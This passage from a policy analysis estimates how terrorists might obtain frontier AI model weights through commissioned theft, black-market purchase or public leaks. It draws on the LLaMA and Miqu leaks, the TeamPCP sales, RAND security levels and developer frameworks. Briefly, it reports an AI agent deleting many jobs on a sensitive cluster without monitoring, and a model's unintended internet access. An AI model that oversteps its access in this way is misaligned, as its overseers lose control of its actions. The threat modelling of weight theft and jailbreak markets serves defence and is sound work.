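It isn't publicly known whether anyone paid, or whether TeamPCP carried out its threat when the week was over. On 17 September 2026, another advert for Mistral's source code appeared on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reported the next day that Mistral denied any break-in. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reported that the code on sale looked a lot like the material from May. Toolradar's *Mistral AI in the Media* lists a further report that Mistral had investigated and found no evidence of a compromise.

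If it was the same code, somebody was selling it again four months after TeamPCP had promised to sell it only once. The first buyer could have resold it, TeamPCP could have broken its promise, or someone else could have obtained a free copy and presented it as a new theft. In each case, the September buyer would have paid for something that other people already had.

### Who would pay, and why a thief might give it away

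TeamPCP made a similar offer for the repositories of GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store code. The Hacker News (2026) reports that TeamPCP and another group, LAPSUS$, asked for $95,000 and again threatened to leak everything for free if nobody bought it. TeamPCP said it had taken at least 3,800 repositories from GitHub. If they were all in the offer, the price was $25 each, compared with about $56 each for Mistral's. The total price for Mistral's repositories was still only about three times the average that brokers ask for administrator control of an ordinary company's accounts.

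These are asking prices, and the threat to leak the files probably lowered what anyone would pay. If a buyer values the files at $100,000 and thinks there is an 80% chance that nobody else will buy them, waiting for the leak is worth $80,000 on average. Buying them for $25,000 is worth $75,000, so the buyer should wait. Paying makes sense only for a buyer who values the files at more than $125,000 or badly needs to be the only one with a copy. A terrorist group has little use for exclusivity, so it would have been among the buyers least likely to pay.

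It is unclear how much money TeamPCP made. Australian police arrested two men, aged 21 and 23, in August 2026. The younger, who described himself as the group's spokesperson, had told KrebsOnSecurity (2026) that he had earned about $20,000 in total. That is less than the asking price for Mistral's files alone, but he also said he had stopped working for the group in March, before the sale. *Australia charges two men for TeamPCP supply-chain hacking spree* (Martin, 2026) reports that prosecutors have charged him with dealing with proceeds of crime worth at least $100,000, though no court has ruled on the amount.

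Police called the group highly organised, while an analyst at Google described it to KrebsOnSecurity as a community of individually skilled people. The group's alleged spokesperson thought he was perhaps five years away from being as skilled as he wanted to be. Yet one of the group's attacks, on a tool that connects users to AI models, collected cloud keys and other secrets from more than 2,500 organisations. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher who followed the group, thinks AI has greatly narrowed the gap between reading about an attack and carrying it out.

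So people far less capable than a state intelligence service can steal source code and keys from technology companies, but this doesn't show that they could steal model weights. Pluto Security's *The Fall of TeamPCP* (2026) repeats a police figure of more than 300 gigabytes taken from over 1,000 organisations, though it says the figure probably came from the group's own boasts. A single leading model is at least ten times that size. One news report says police have extracted 100 terabytes from one address they searched, but nobody has said how much of that was stolen.

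One worry about The Com is that a hacker would give a stolen model away, and TeamPCP makes that worry more concrete. Eriksen saw a mixture of money, disruption, attention and ideology in the group's motives. In May somebody put the code of its main attack software online, and the group then offered a $1,000 prize for the biggest attack carried out with it. People who behave like this might well publish a frontier model if they got one.

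One of the group may also have been an extremist. KrebsOnSecurity found that one person in the group's chat server was an active member of an Australian neo-Nazi organisation, and a source identified that person as one of the two men arrested. The charges concern computer crime and its proceeds, and nobody has alleged that the group worked for terrorists. It is still the closest known case of a possible recruit to a violent movement being among hackers who had just taken an AI company's code, and he would not have needed to buy it.

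An outside buyer would have risked more than the purchase price. According to Pluto Security, the rival group ShinyHunters first cheated TeamPCP, then broke into its systems and passed some of its conversations and stolen material to the police. Those conversations could have included messages from anyone who had written to TeamPCP about a purchase.

### Weights that leaked

Leaked weights have spread much faster and more widely than any of this code. Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four language models, on 24 February 2023 and offered the weights to approved researchers. A week later, someone posted a link to them on the message board 4chan. The link led to a file-sharing network whose users pass on the files they download, so Meta had no central copy to remove. The complete set was about 220 gigabytes, which takes roughly five hours to download on a home connection of 100 megabits a second.

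Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted copies of LLaMA or links to them, with little effect. By 10 March a programmer had published software that ran the smallest model on an ordinary laptop. On 13 March, 17 days after Meta announced LLaMA as a restricted research release, researchers at Stanford showed that they could retrain the same model to follow instructions for less than $600. Users then merged LLaMA with other models and shared the results under new names. In July Meta published LLaMA's successor for anyone to download.

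The second leak came from an employee of one of Mistral's early customers. On 28 January 2024 an unknown user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. People who tried it noticed that it answered very much like Mistral's models and did surprisingly well on tests, and they argued for three days about what it was. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then confirmed that the customer's employee had leaked a compressed copy of an older model, with a hidden mark to identify its origin. Mensch didn't demand its removal and jokingly suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral.

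For those three days, thousands of enthusiasts had the complete file, ran it on their own machines and compared notes in public, but they couldn't be sure what it was until the developer told them. A terrorist group that bought one copy of stolen weights and had no experts would find it much harder to tell, and it couldn't ask the developer. The hidden mark didn't prevent the leak, but it may have helped Mistral work out who was responsible.

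LLaMA and Miqu were both leaked by someone who had a legitimate copy or had got one from such a person, and both were free. Both facts fit the expectation that terrorists would get weights late and for free. However, researchers and customers don't normally receive today's closed frontier models as files, so there are fewer opportunities for this kind of leak. These models are also larger. At the same home connection speed, three terabytes would take nearly three days to download, which would slow a leak but not stop it. Running the model would be a bigger obstacle, since a laptop couldn't do it.

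Leaked weights have usually come from people who were allowed to have them. The exception is NovelAI, a company that sells AI-generated stories and pictures, which reported a break-in at its code repositories in October 2022. Its image-generating models and source code were soon circulating on file-sharing networks, and hobbyists mixed the models into a large share of the anime-style models that followed. NovelAI had built the stolen models by retraining a public one, and they were small enough to fit on a home computer, but their weights were closed.

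### Has anyone stolen a closed frontier model?

As of 5 December 2026, no developer, government or court appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a closed frontier model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* had found no confirmed case up to December 2025. Over the following year, hobbyists used Mythos Preview, contractors had a key they should not have had, and two adverts offered Mistral's code, but nobody involved showed that they had a frontier model's weights.

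Companies don't always announce what they lose. The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal message forum in early 2023 and taken details from staff discussions about the company's technology. OpenAI had told its employees and board but not the public. It said the hacker had not reached the systems where it builds its models. Anthropic itself didn't know about the missing filters for eleven months, because the logs that might have revealed the problem were also off.

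The absence of reports is therefore much better evidence against a public leak than against a quiet theft. A public leak would be very hard to miss, since strangers traced Miqu to Mistral within days. An example with invented figures shows the difference. If each event had a 20% chance of having happened before we checked the record, and a quiet theft would stay secret 70% of the time, finding no report lowers the probability of a theft only to about 15% (0.14/0.94). If a public leak would go unnoticed 5% of the time, finding no report lowers its probability to about 1% (0.01/0.81).

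A terrorist group could use a publicly leaked model immediately, but a copy that a foreign intelligence service stole in secret would help the group only if the service, or someone who worked there, passed it on or leaked it. The incidents at AI companies can't show how likely that is, because they involved outer layers such as vendors, testing platforms and developers' own machines. A company that is careless with those may still guard its weights well.

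## Security assessments of who could steal weights and who would misuse them

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported that security reviews had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level RAND designed to stop criminal syndicates and insiders (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). Reuters couldn't verify the story, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

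Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) adds that the companies would have to isolate systems from outside networks, control suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access, which could slow their research. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, from the newsletter attacksurfaceai, also puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. The two estimates may draw on the same public information, so their agreement adds only a little confidence.

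### What "just below" means

The failure to reach SL3 matters more for theft by hired criminals than for theft by China, which press coverage concentrated on. SL3 is the important threshold against a commissioned theft, but RAND did not design it to stop a determined state. Faisal writes that a company at SL3 can keep out cybercrime syndicates. RAND says only that such a company "likely" can, and neither claim covers a company that hasn't reached SL3.

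A company just below SL3 has nearly all the SL3 measures, so it is surely better protected than one that stopped at SL2, the level for lone professionals, even though on a strict reading it has only the assurance of SL2. Suppose that each attempt by a competent criminal crew has a 20% chance of success against a company at SL3 and a 30% chance against one just below it (both figures are invented). After five independent attempts, the chance that at least one has succeeded is 67% at SL3 and 83% just below it. So the number of serious attempts matters more than the gap between the two ratings, and nobody outside the companies knows that number.

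It also matters which measures are missing. A company that lacks only a strong programme against insider threats might resist a hired crew but still lose its weights to a bribed engineer. Neither Faisal nor Mehta reports which measures the reviewers found missing.

Anthropic objected that RAND made the assessments without access to its internal systems. The objection is fair, because outsiders can't give credit for defences the company has never announced. But they can't see hidden weaknesses either. No outsider could have known that Anthropic's biological filters were off for contractors, and Anthropic itself didn't know for eleven months. The lack of access makes the rating less reliable, but it doesn't mean the true security level is higher.

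### The attackers Anthropic plans for

Anthropic calls its own standard ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company says that this standard protects its more capable models against most non-state attackers, including cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. It leaves three kinds of attacker out of scope:

- state-sponsored programmes that specifically target Anthropic
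- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from unknown software flaws
- "sophisticated insiders"

The February report doesn't name terrorist organisations among the attackers Anthropic expects to stop. An earlier version of the standard, in the company's policy from October 2024, listed them alongside hacktivists, criminal hackers, corporate spies and the company's own employees. The omission probably means little, because terrorist groups are still non-state attackers and the newer list gives only examples. A group that attacked Anthropic with its own members would also be among the weakest attackers on either list. The exclusions matter more for a group that hires someone else to attack.

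The treatment of employees has changed more. In May 2025, about a week before it released its first model under ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. It defines these insiders by access rather than skill, as anyone who has lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. An ordinary engineer with the right permissions counts, so the standard does not cover the employees best placed to steal a model. RAND's SL3 does cover insiders. Anthropic could therefore meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3, which may be part of the reason for the December rating.

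A terrorist group that hired an ordinary criminal crew would face defences that Anthropic considers adequate. Anthropic doesn't consider them adequate against the ten strongest groups, which it doesn't name, or against a bribed engineer with the right access. Hezbollah probably isn't one of the ten, because although it has a state behind it, its best-documented hackers used flaws that were already public.

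Security measures can hinder even attackers who are outside their scope. At Anthropic, a second employee has to approve requests for access to the weights, and only approved devices can log in to the systems that hold them. Peter Williams acted alone when he copied Trenchant's hacking tools, and a similar approval rule might have forced him to deceive or recruit a colleague. However, Claude also runs on the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some of the people who could reach the machines it runs on may not work for Anthropic.

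Anthropic's August 2026 report excluded states and sophisticated insiders from its scope. It said that no frontier developer could yet stop them, according to ai.rud.is, and gave three reasons to expect the problem to get worse. The first is that the company is adding computers at providers whose security varies, and the second is that attackers are gaining from better models faster than defenders are. The third, which bears directly on criminal markets, is that people who relied on ordinary accounts have more to gain from stealing the weights as developers check customers more strictly and make their models harder to imitate.

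The most valuable target may also be a model the public has never seen. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes an unreleased model that Anthropic's staff use heavily and the company doesn't plan to sell. A thief could ask more for such a model, but a buyer would find a fake harder to spot without a public version to compare it with.

### Why a plot might need months of help

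Anthropic's main worry about terrorists is that an individual or small group with modest resources could use its models to make a known biological weapon. It expects such a project to take months, because the biological work is slow and complicated. A non-expert would probably need dozens of answers from the model over weeks or months, as new problems came up.

This assumption affects how useful each kind of access is. A jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards) or a stolen password is of limited use if the developer blocks it after a few days. A stolen copy of the weights suits a long project much better because nobody can cut off access partway through. Anthropic admits that it could be wrong, and that someone might get a detailed plan in a single session and carry it out without further help. In that case a stolen copy would offer less advantage, since a brief lapse in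 the safeguards would be nearly as useful.

The evidence that a model would help is suggestive but limited. In a trial that the consultancy Deloitte graded for Anthropic, people had two days to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 without safeguards scored 63% on average, against 25% for those who had only the internet, but every participant made critical errors. Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out. Opus 4 dates from 2025, and according to a review by MCNAIR, Anthropic already treats several later models as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known chemical or biological weapons.

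Anthropic lists eight ways a plotter might get lasting help from its models. One is to steal the weights, which it thinks would be very challenging for most attackers. Another is to use a version without safeguards that an earlier thief has made widely available. It thinks this is unlikely too, partly because the thief would have to spread the model without Anthropic noticing and shutting it down. Anthropic probably would notice a public leak, but it's hard to see how it would shut one down. Meta tried with LLaMA and failed. Anthropic redacted part of its reasoning on this point, so it may have an answer it prefers not to publish.

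The published list doesn't include a private purchase of stolen weights, though that could be the one entry that Anthropic redacted in full. The closest published entry is the purchase of a secret jailbreak on the black market. Anthropic thinks this is unlikely because the seller would have to find a few buyers who all kept the secret, and the plotter would risk detection by buying it. The jailbreak has to stay secret because it becomes worthless once Anthropic hears about it and fixes the flaw. Only the risk of detection applies to buying stolen weights, since a stolen copy keeps working after its developer finds out.

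### What other standards ask for

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also recommends standards for the whole industry. It says that a developer whose model could help people with basic training make known weapons should show that neither use of the model nor theft of its weights makes small teams significantly more dangerous. This goal would cover theft on commission. But the expected security measures are precautions against "opportunistic" theft, which does not include theft by a crew paid to get one particular model.

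The policy recommends much stronger security, roughly SL4, for models that could help expert teams develop new weapons or could do the work of large research teams. For the second group, it also recommends limits on what insiders, including the chief executive, can do. Anthropic doesn't promise to meet these recommendations if its competitors don't.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses RAND's levels. It recommends security at about SL2 for models that could give attackers with low to medium resources serious help with weapons of mass destruction, though SL2 isn't meant to stop a criminal syndicate. It recommends SL3 or SL4 for models that could greatly speed up AI research. These are recommended minimums, and Google's actual defences may well be stronger, since it has protected valuable data from capable hackers for many years.

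The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires a set of security controls once a model reaches "High" capability, for example by helping novices make known biological or chemical threats. It doesn't tie these controls to a RAND level. The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, which all three companies have signed, lets each developer set its own security goal but specifies some of the attackers the goal must cover.

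| Standard | Models it applies to | Security it asks for | Insiders with access to weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's ASL-3, February 2026 | Those that could help meaningfully with the threats it prioritises | Protection against most non-state attackers | Out of scope |
| OpenAI's framework, April 2025 | "High" capability, such as helping novices make known biological threats | A list of controls, with no RAND level | Limits on access |
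| Google DeepMind's framework, September 2025 | Those that could give modestly resourced attackers serious help with such weapons | About SL2 | SL2 doesn't cover them |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | The most capable general-purpose models | A goal the developer sets, covering non-state outsiders and other expected attackers | Included |

The EU code has the broadest wording of the four, but it lets developers set their own security goals, and so decide how capable an outsider they must stop. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both recommend less security for a model that could help terrorists make a known weapon than for one that could automate AI research, even though such a weapon could kill many people.

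### Are thieves and mass killers different people?

The lower requirement makes sense if the people who can steal weights are not the people who would use them for mass murder. States and criminal syndicates have the skill, but a pandemic would kill their own citizens and customers. The groups that might want one have been bad at hacking. To prevent this harm, security therefore only has to keep out the few who want to cause it. Dave Banerjee similarly thinks that low-capability attackers are very unlikely to steal weights.

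The record of terrorist hacking supports this argument as it applies to direct theft. But the argument covers only the thief, and other people can use a stolen copy in ways the thief didn't plan. The tools that Williams sold passed through several hands within about three years. A criminal who doesn't want to kill anyone could still sell a model to terrorists if he is careless about the buyer or fails to recognise him. Richer and safer customers would probably still come first.

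Leaks are a more serious problem for the argument, since terrorists can get a published model without dealing with the thief. A government that steals a model would presumably want to keep it secret but could still lose control of it, as the NSA did with the hacking tools that the Shadow Brokers published. Each new holder of a model is also a new target for theft, and some will guard it less well than the developer did.

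An insider with extreme views would contradict the argument's premise, because the same person would have both access and motive. The American anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people, may be a precedent. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory, had sent them. He died before any trial, and a later review by the National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, years of authorised work with a dangerous material put him in a better position than any outsider. The Aum Shinrikyo member at Mitsubishi also had access and was loyal to a violent group, but his employer was not a suitable source for a weapon of mass murder.

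Some recent misuse of AI involved people with scientific training. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reports that Anthropic's September 2026 study of misuse includes researchers who used its models to develop biological weapons. WDBO reports more cautiously that someone asked Claude to help make a virus more harmful. Neither report shows that these people wanted to kill large numbers of civilians. They might have worked for a state or been reckless. These cases are a reason to doubt that everyone dangerous is an amateur, but training in biology doesn't give anyone access to an AI company's servers. The insiders who could steal weights are a few engineers and administrators, who are easier to watch because there are so few of them.

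State sponsorship is a weaker objection. Iran could in principle steal a model and share it with Hezbollah, combining Iran's skill with Hezbollah's willingness to use violence. But Iran has given its allies rockets for decades without, as far as anyone knows, giving them biological or nuclear weapons. A sponsor that hands over a model can't control how the group uses it, and might face retaliation for an attack it didn't order. The sponsor could instead keep the weights on its own computers and let the group send requests to the model, cutting off access whenever it liked.

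AI may also close the gap between skilled and unskilled attackers, as Anthropic (2026) argues in its September study. If this happens for attacks on well-defended companies, ranking attackers by staff and budget will underestimate small groups. The argument for modest security depends on unskilled attackers staying unskilled, which is becoming less likely each year.

The argument is good evidence against a terrorist group stealing weights by itself, but much weaker evidence about what happens after someone else has stolen them. A company that wants to keep its model from terrorists therefore has to plan for any thief who might sell or lose control of a copy, including some who are far more capable than terrorists.

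### Would anyone find out about a theft?

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company has to notice the copying. As one defence, Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems. If a thief could take out one megabyte a second (an invented figure) without raising an alarm, stealing a three-terabyte model would take about 35 days, which gives the company many chances to notice. A copy compressed to a quarter of the size, with some loss of quality, would take about nine days.

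Such limits work only if the monitoring covers the right systems, and Anthropic has missed serious problems in its own. ai.rud.is describes an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. No automatic monitoring covered the agent or the employee who had started it. Staff found out only because the jobs disappeared, and a thief quietly copying weights wouldn't leave such a clue. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, points to tests in which a model had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times. Anthropic didn't notice until a later review, which it began after problems at OpenAI. Neither incident involved stolen weights, and a company may watch its weights more closely than its experiments.

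A sale might be easier to detect than the theft. Anthropic pays outside firms to search criminal forums for jailbreaks and leaked passwords, and those firms would probably notice an open advert for its weights but are less likely to see a private offer. Similarly, they had found no secret universal jailbreaks, but Anthropic couldn't tell whether none were for sale or the firms had failed to get into the places where they were sold.

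If a company discovers a theft, the law may not require it to tell anyone. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency services office. But a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. That part of the law therefore doesn't require a company to report a theft it discovers before anyone is hurt, when a warning would be most useful. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours, starting in 2027.

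The EU code is stricter on this point. Companies that sign it promise to tell the EU's AI Office about a serious breach, such as the theft of weights, within five days of learning of it, whether or not anyone is hurt. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal for US federal law would also make the theft itself reportable, within 15 days (Anthropic, 2026). Both deadlines start when the company learns of the theft, so they don't apply to thefts it hasn't detected.

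A report to a government usually isn't made public. California exempts these reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised summaries, and Anthropic's proposal would also keep them confidential. Confidentiality is useful because an announcement could tell criminals that a genuine copy exists, helping buyers tell real offers from fakes. Mistral did this by accident when its chief executive confirmed that Miqu was real. Listed companies must separately tell investors about a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, unless the US attorney general allows a delay for national security or public safety. That rule would make a known theft from Google harder to hide, though Google would first have to decide that the theft was material.

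The company would therefore probably learn of a theft first, then perhaps a government, and the public last or never. Police could still act on a confidential report, for example by posing as buyers or sellers.

### What outsiders can check

Almost none of these security judgements rests on evidence that outsiders can fully examine. The December ratings became public through anonymous sources, and Anthropic says the reviewers had not seen inside the company. Anthropic can see its own systems, but it is judging its own work. It lists ten security controls, including two-person approval and hardware keys for logging in. In its August report, it redacted its caveats on six of them and, according to ai.rud.is, did not identify the six. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of weak points would help a thief, but it means readers can't tell whether the caveats are minor or serious.

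Independent review has been useful where Anthropic has allowed it. The research organisation METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". The error was small and in a different part of the report from the one discussed here, but nobody could have caught it without seeing the underlying answers. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and found several new weaknesses, some of which the company has since fixed. According to thezvi, the trust that oversees Anthropic could have requested an external review of the August report but didn't.

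The judgements about weapons are no easier to check. MCNAIR calls on Anthropic to work with outsiders on new tests and to commission independent risk assessments. Even with full access, reviewers would struggle to test the central assumption that a plot needs months of help, because there have been too few biological attacks to learn from and an experiment would be unethical.

Weight security is easier to test. A company can hire a team to try to steal its weights, with roughly the people, time and money that RAND assumes a criminal syndicate would have. Anthropic wants the law to require developers to run tests of this general kind regularly and tell a government agency what categories of problem they find. Ten attempts at RAND's upper budget of $1 million each would cost $10 million, far less than it cost to train GPT-4. If all ten failed, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that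 such a team's chance of success is below about 26% per attempt. That limit is loose, but it would be better evidence than any of the published ratings.

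## A worked estimate: money, computing power and the chance of each route

An AI company could easily afford ten test attacks on its own weights at $1 million each. A few terrorist groups could afford ten real attacks at that price, but most terrorists couldn't afford one.

### Which groups could pay

Al-Shabaab, al-Qaeda's affiliate in Somalia, is probably the richest. It collects money at dozens of road checkpoints, taxes imports into Mogadishu and extorts businesses. *Commerce under siege* (2025), a study by the organised-crime research group GI-TOC, puts al-Shabaab's revenue at more than $100 million a year. That figure is rough. The experts who monitor sanctions on Somalia told the UN Security Council (2025) only that the group had "ample revenue", because their finance specialist had started work just weeks before the report was due.

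JNIM, in West Africa, comes second. Its reported $50 million ransom was for a member of a Gulf royal family it abducted in September 2025, according to the UN Security Council's *Thirty-seventh report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2026). Unconfirmed reports say the deal also included arms and the release of prisoners. According to *The UN Monitoring Team’s latest report* (2026), from the American think tank FDD, the UN team's next report traced the ransom to al-Qaeda's senior leadership.

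Islamic State is much poorer than it was. Vision of Humanity credits it with $2.9 billion from ransoms, forced taxes and oil smuggling, but much of that depended on territory it has since lost. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF, 2025), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against terrorist financing, reports that Islamic State has been digging up cash it once buried in Iraq and Syria, and attributes this to a shortage of funds. The Saudi newspaper Okaz, summarising a UN report from 2025, says the group had cut its fighters' pay to $50–70 a month and often paid late. Its Afghan branch, Islamic State Khorasan, was apparently better off, with savings of about $10 million.

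The table compares these sums with $1 million, RAND's upper budget for one operation by a criminal syndicate (OC3).

| Group | Recent money | OC3 operations it would cover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Al-Shabaab | Over $100 million a year | At least 100 a year |
| JNIM | One ransom of about $50 million | 50, once |
| Islamic State Khorasan | Savings of about $10 million | 10, once |
| Islamic State in Somalia, before a 2025 offensive | About $4 million a year | 4 a year |
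| Islamic State supporters in Malaysia | $12,000 to $18,000 a year | None |

The Malaysian figure comes from the UN team's account of a network of 100 to 150 people who each paid about $120 a year in membership fees. The network could have paid for one operation by a lone professional, for which RAND budgets $10,000. Individual attackers usually have even less. FATF describes them living on wages, benefits, family support and petty crime.

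The rich groups can't spend all of this on hackers because they also pay fighters, support the families of the dead and buy weapons. At $60 a month, $1 million pays nearly 1,400 fighters for a year, so a commander would need a good reason to spend it on a stolen AI model. The hackers might also want far more than $1 million. With a one-in-ten chance of success, they would need about $10 million to break even, which is all of Islamic State Khorasan's savings but a tenth of Al-Shabaab's yearly revenue.

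Moving the money is another obstacle. JNIM collects most of its ransoms in cash, and a hacker on another continent will probably want cryptocurrency. Islamic State Khorasan lost control of about $100,000 in cryptocurrency when police arrested the only people who could open the digital wallets. Large transfers are possible, though. According to research cited by FATF, Islamic State's Somali finance office sent hundreds of thousands of dollars to operatives in South Africa, who passed cash on to other countries.

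A more important limit is that the groups with the most money don't seem especially interested in causing mass casualties abroad. They are mostly insurgents who want to control territory. The UN team noted that Al-Shabaab's attacks in Mogadishu in the second half of 2025 focused on military targets rather than on killing many civilians. Small cells and lone attackers in the West often do want to kill civilians but have hardly any money.

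Al-Qaeda's leadership could be the exception, so it matters where JNIM's ransom goes. The UN team says the leadership still wants "spectacular" attacks that attract worldwide attention. Even a tenth of the ransom would pay for five OC3 operations. But Chu Hai College's *The UN Thirty-eighth Report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* describes the leaders as marginalised and their ability to organise attacks abroad as unclear.

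Money therefore constrains small cells, but it doesn't explain why no rich group is known to have commissioned a theft. The number of groups that could afford one may also be growing. Navy Times' *Experts warn terrorism threat is rising in Africa as US pulls back* (2026) quotes an assessment by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, that most African terrorist groups are gaining fighters, money and freedom to move.

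### What it takes to run a copy

Leading developers don't publish the size of their closed models, so this estimate uses the largest open-weight models as a guide. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights) and takes up roughly one terabyte. A closed frontier model could be several times larger.

Renting machines that can hold a one-terabyte model costs tens of dollars an hour, and buying them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. For a three-terabyte model, both costs would roughly triple, to about $100 an hour to rent or $1 million to buy. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and hardware prices change quickly.

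RAND's estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens is much lower, but it presumably assumes a machine that is always busy. At that price, a plotter who needs 100 long answers of 2,000 tokens each would pay less than a dollar. A plotter who rents a whole machine pays for every hour, including time spent reading the answers. At $100 an hour, 100 hours would cost $10,000. That is too much for many lone attackers, but the Malaysian network could have paid it from a year's fees.

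A group that rents computing power has to put the stolen model on a company's computers and give that company a name and a means of payment. Okaz reports that Islamic State has tried using AI-forged documents to get past identity checks at financial services, so it might try the same with a computing company. The company might also notice an unusual file, particularly if the developer had warned it about a theft.

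Owning the machines avoids this risk but creates others. Islamic State's Somali branch had its main base in remote mountains, where it paid couriers up to $1,000 to bring in a box of supplies, according to the UN Security Council's experts. A server for a large model weighs more than 100 kilograms and can draw about ten kilowatts, as much as eight American homes use on average. When Puntland's security forces overran the area in 2025, they seized computers and satellite equipment along with weapons. A flat in a city with reliable electricity would suit such a server much better, but the police could find it more easily there.

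Skill is probably a bigger obstacle than hardware. Hobbyists can run Kimi K2 because Moonshot explained how it works and programmers wrote free software for it. A terrorist who bought only the stolen weights of a closed model would have no such help and would need an engineer who could work out what was missing. After a public leak, thousands of enthusiasts would work on the same problem and share their results, as they did with LLaMA. Somebody might also run the leaked model as a service, and a terrorist would then need only an internet connection.

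### What a stolen model adds to a free one

A stolen copy is valuable only to the extent that it outperforms the best open-weight model, which is free.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2024 it had estimated a lag of about a year. The two estimates used different methods, so the lag may have shrunk by less than the difference between them. Both are more than a year old, and open-weight models are still some months behind. A lag of three to twelve months seems a reasonable range.

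With a gap that short, a stolen model loses its advantage quickly. Suppose a thief steals a model on the day of its release, and that copying the files, finding a buyer, delivering the model and getting it running takes four months. If open-weight models are three months behind, the buyer gets a slightly worse model than it could have downloaded for free. If they are twelve months behind, the buyer has an advantage for eight months. Anthropic expects a biological plot to take months, so open-weight models might catch up before the plotters finish.

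The stolen copy could be more valuable than this suggests, because the gap is normally measured between models the public can use, and a company may have a better one in-house, like Anthropic's unreleased model. If such a model is six months ahead of anything on sale, the thief gains those six months on top of the measured gap.

The other is that an average gap covers many kinds of task, and a terrorist might care about only one. Some developers of open-weight models remove dangerous material from the training data. OpenAI filtered out text about chemical and biological weapons for the open-weight models it released in August 2025. An open-weight model could therefore match a closed one at programming and still be worse at dangerous biology. But filtering works only if every leading open-weight developer does it, since a terrorist can choose whichever model is most useful.

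Whether the free models are already good enough may also matter more than how far they trail the newest ones. Claude Opus 4, the model in Deloitte's weapons-planning trial, came out in May 2025. If open-weight models are no more than a year behind, the best of them reached Opus 4's general ability by about May 2026. If that level is enough to help a terrorist, stealing a newer model adds little to the existing danger. But if a plot needs a much better model, the next few months of progress could matter a great deal, and so could a theft.

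### The four routes as chains

We can estimate the chance of a terrorist getting a working copy by breaking each route into five steps and multiplying their probabilities. Someone must take the weights, a copy must reach a seller or the public, and a mass-casualty actor must seek a copy, obtain a genuine one and be able to run it. That actor can be a large group, a small cell or one person.

The percentages below are illustrative guesses informed by the evidence. They cover all leading developers combined over one year, and each assumes that the other events needed for it have happened. Each cell gives a low and a high case.

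| Link | Commission a theft | Buy access, then steal | Buy from an earlier thief | Download a public leak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights are taken | 5–30% | 0.1–3% | 3–30% | 3–30% |
| A copy reaches a seller or the public | 100% | 100% | 2–20% | 5–30% |
| A mass-casualty actor seeks it | 0.5–5% | 0.5–5% | 5–30% | 50–90% |
| The actor obtains a genuine copy | 20–50% | 100% | 10–40% | 90–100% |
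| The actor can run it | 30–80% | 50–90% | 30–80% | 50–90% |
| **Low case** | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 400,000 | 1 in 1.1 million | 1 in 3,000 |
| **High case** | 1 in 170 | 1 in 740 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 14 |
| **Geometric mean of the two** | 1 in 3,300 | 1 in 17,000 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 200 |

For example, the low case for a commissioned theft is 5% × 100% × 0.5% × 20% × 30%, or 0.0015%. In the first two columns, a terrorist group starts the theft, so the top row is the chance that an attempt succeeds. The 100% entries mark links that these routes skip, because a hired thief already has the copy and a group that steals the weights itself doesn't need a seller.

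The geometric mean is the square root of the product of the low and high cases. It is a more sensible midpoint than the ordinary average when a range covers several orders of magnitude, because the ordinary average is then about half the high case, no matter how small the low case is.

### Where the numbers come from

**Weights are taken.** The 5–30% for a hired crew is based on December 2026 reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. The figure for a group that buys access and does the rest itself is much lower because terrorist hackers have a poor record, but it isn't zero because AI has helped individuals do work that used to take a team. The 3–30% in the last two columns covers theft by anyone, including states, and leaks by people with legitimate access. The low end is 3% because no theft of a closed frontier model has been confirmed, and the high end allows for a secret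 theft.

**A copy reaches a seller or the public.** Most thefts probably wouldn't lead to a sale, because a state would want to keep what it stole. However, Peter Williams's hacking tools spread beyond their first buyer. Publication seems somewhat more likely than a sale to strangers, since LLaMA, Miqu and NovelAI's models all ended up online for free.

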